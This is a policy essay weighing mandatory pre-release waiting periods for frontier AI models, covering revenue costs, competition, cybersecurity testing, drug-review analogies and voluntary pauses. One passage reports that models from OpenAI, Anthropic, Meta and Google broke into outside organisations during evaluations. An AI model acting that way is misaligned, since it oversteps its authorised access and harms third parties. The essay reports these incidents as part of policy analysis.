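These conversions are rough, because a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness or danger. But the comparison matters for how long a waiting period should be. If a law held back closed models for 90 days while foreign developers of open models carried on as before, the public gap would shrink from four months to about one. A criminal who wanted the held model's abilities could then get something similar, without safeguards, about a month after its release. Open developers might slow down too if they learn from the closed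 models' answers, but nobody knows by how much.

### What the delay costs

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the money at stake. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* in the Hindustan Times. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45 per cent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

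If all of this growth came from new models, a delay would shift the whole revenue curve back by the same number of days. A 10-day delay would then lower quarterly revenue by about 4 per cent, or some $670 million, and a 70-day delay would lower it by about 25 per cent, or $4 billion. The actual loss would be much smaller, because the company would keep selling its older models during the wait and some of its growth comes from customers who would have signed up anyway.

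A developer loses most when it has to wait and its rivals don't. thezvi partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in one quarter to its models being less useful in practice, relative to others, for a time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A 30-day delay that applied to only one company would use up more than half of a lead that long.

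During a waiting period, users go without the new model's benefits, which could be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a waiting period delayed all such cures by even ten days, many people would die who would otherwise have been cured. Most of that research would continue during the wait, though, because laboratories would still have the previous model, and a law could let hospitals and universities join a supervised preview. Amodei argues in the same essay that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up.

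OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a rough measure of how much the company's researchers value the best programming agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. Asked what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the researchers gave median answers of 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Those are large shares, but the researchers were comparing having the best agents with losing them, while a waiting period takes away only the difference between the newest model and the one before it.

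People who defend computer systems may need a new model more urgently than other customers. In tests by Epoch AI, the open model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but users had not yet received. Criminals can download such a model today. A waiting period that kept better models from defenders as well as attackers would help the attackers. The law should therefore let selected defenders use the model during the wait, as Anthropic and the June executive order did.

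A waiting period's effect on international competition depends on whether it delays only a model's release or also further research. Amodei says that leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Delaying release by 90 days would take a quarter to a half of that lead in the market but little of the lead in research, because the American developer would already have the model and could build on it.

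A delay hurts a small company more than a large one. A start-up with a single product and costs of $20 million a month would spend that much during a 30-day delay with nothing new to sell, while a company like Google has many other sources of income. Revenue thresholds like California's would exempt most start-ups from the waiting period, but firms that build their products on a licensed developer's model and can't launch until that model is released would still be delayed.

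### Estimates from telephones and drugs

Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated in 1991 that the FCC's slowness in licensing mobile telephones had cost the United States about $86 billion. That delay lasted at least ten years, during which almost nobody could buy mobile phone service. The estimate is a good argument against an open-ended approval process, but it is of little use for judging the cost of a ten-day delay to the sixth model released in nine months.

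Research on drugs comes closer because it measures harms as well as benefits. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the FDA committed to review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years.

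Faster drug review was clearly worthwhile on those figures, but the result is hard to apply to AI models for two reasons. First, a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new model can still use a recent one. Second, drugs mostly harm the people who take them, and doctors can count those harms afterwards. The worst harms from a frontier model would fall on people who never used it, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate an average.

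### What the time may buy

The best evidence that time before release is useful comes from computer security. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and that partner organisations had been using it to find and repair flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious or critical flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The increase suggests that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many of them criminals would otherwise have found first.

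The Firefox tests add a complication, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is and protects only the people who have installed it. If testers find that a model is good at using fixes to attack people who haven't installed them, the most useful waiting period is the time fixes take to reach most users. That may be days for a browser and years for hospital equipment.

So far there is little sign of a wave of attacks. Epoch AI's data show that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Fable 5 was released in June, according to a link in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The safeguards and early repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. We can't tell which from the figures alone.

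A wait before release also would not have prevented the most alarming incidents of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's and Meta's happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, and Anthropic found its own when it reviewed evaluation runs. More time for testing could produce more such accidents unless testers improve their security.

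A waiting period that applies to every company could also reduce the pressure on developers to hurry. If every company must wait 30 days, none of them loses customers to a rival by allowing three weeks for tests. But companies would then race to file first. A company might even file an unfinished model to start the waiting period sooner, unless large changes to the model restart it.

### Pauses that developers chose

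Several developers delayed their own work in 2026 although no law required it. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its technology against theft and make its models behave more reliably. Anthropic had already put off the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its own researchers' safety concerns.

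Six weeks is longer than the 30-day period in many proposals, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise does not show that investors think delay costs the company nothing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

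The same post asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened. Anthropic set the original date and the new one, it decides when its safety work is good enough, and it released Fable 5.2 on schedule in the meantime. These objections are fair, although, as the post concedes, a company takes a legal risk if it invents a delay in a share prospectus. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. They may be able to check such dates in future. A legally required waiting period would be easier to verify, because the regulator would know when the developer filed and everyone could see when it released the model.

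An earlier case is closer to a wait before release. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, from February to June, which is longer than any fixed period in the bills of 2024 to 2026. It probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in Amodei's words as the blog quotes them. The company still later made the largest share offering on record, so a long hold on one model need not ruin a developer that has others to sell, though a smaller developer might not have survived it.

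Amodei also wants a different kind of waiting period, in which a new model with significantly greater abilities could not contribute to research on more capable successors for 60 to 90 days. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic will try this for 14 days, with an exception for work on safety and security.

Unlike a wait before release, this rule could slow progress itself. Suppose a company takes 180 days to go from one generation to the next and needs the newest model's help to start on the next one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days and cut the pace by a third. A 14-day wait would cut it by about 7 per cent. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so both effects would be smaller. A legislature could run the two waiting periods at the same time, since testers would want to study the same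 model for both purposes.

Even people who are wary of regulation may accept a short wait. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to rely on existing laws but calls short delays to complete safety testing "a reasonable compromise". He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model for its own research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with the company's research tools.

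The case for some fixed minimum grows stronger as development speeds up. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly to leave enough time for evaluation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But faster development also means that each day of waiting delays more progress, so the regulator would need to review the length of the period every year or two.

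### Ways to shorten the delay

Early notice shortens the wait. If the developer tells the regulator some weeks ahead that a model is coming, the testers can settle the paperwork and adapt their tests before the period starts. Levi and colleagues recommend that developers consider the security clearances their staff will need for classified evaluations. Clearances should be handled early so that they don't use up days of the testing period. The developer could also give testers an early version, provided the testers retest the final one.

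Running reviews in parallel saves more time. Until October the United States wanted to clear new models before UK AISI could test them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that American officials had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until the officials considered them secure. If a 20-day British review followed a 30-day American one, Tarnbrook's smooth release would come 30 days late. If the reviews ran together, it would come 10 days late, and the two teams could compare results in time to investigate any differences.

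Minor updates need a faster procedure or an exemption from the wait. If every release had to wait 30 days, a developer that updates its model every week would always have four or five updates waiting, each based on one that was still unreleased. With a change plan or an agreed definition of a minor update, W is zero for most of these updates. Testers can then spend their time on the few releases that might bring new dangers.

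A deadline shortens the delay only if missing it has consequences. The EPA usually overruns its 90-day limit for reviewing new chemicals, because companies must wait for its decision even after the limit passes. If a developer may release its model when the period ends, the regulator has to finish on time or find grounds for a stay. A short time limit for rejecting incomplete filings, like the SEC's, would stop officials from getting around a strict deadline by keeping filings in a long queue before the review period starts.

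Under a binding deadline, officials who run out of time may approve what they would have preferred to examine further. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the risk is plausible and is another reason to allow a single extension of fixed length.

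Early termination, as in merger review, would also reduce the delay. If Tarnbrook's testers finished on day 20 of a 30-day period and found nothing, ending the period then would cut the added delay from 10 days to zero.

Recognising tests done abroad would let more waiting periods end early. If UK AISI has already measured how well a model attacks computer networks, an American regulator could check the method and repeat a sample of the runs. This works only if both bodies tested the same version with similar access, and it would not cover tests that depend on one country's classified information. Recognition also depends on politics. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a report that the Trump administration had withdrawn its objection to early British access by 11 October. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the British AI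 minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An American law that relied on British tests would need a rule for what happens if they stop.
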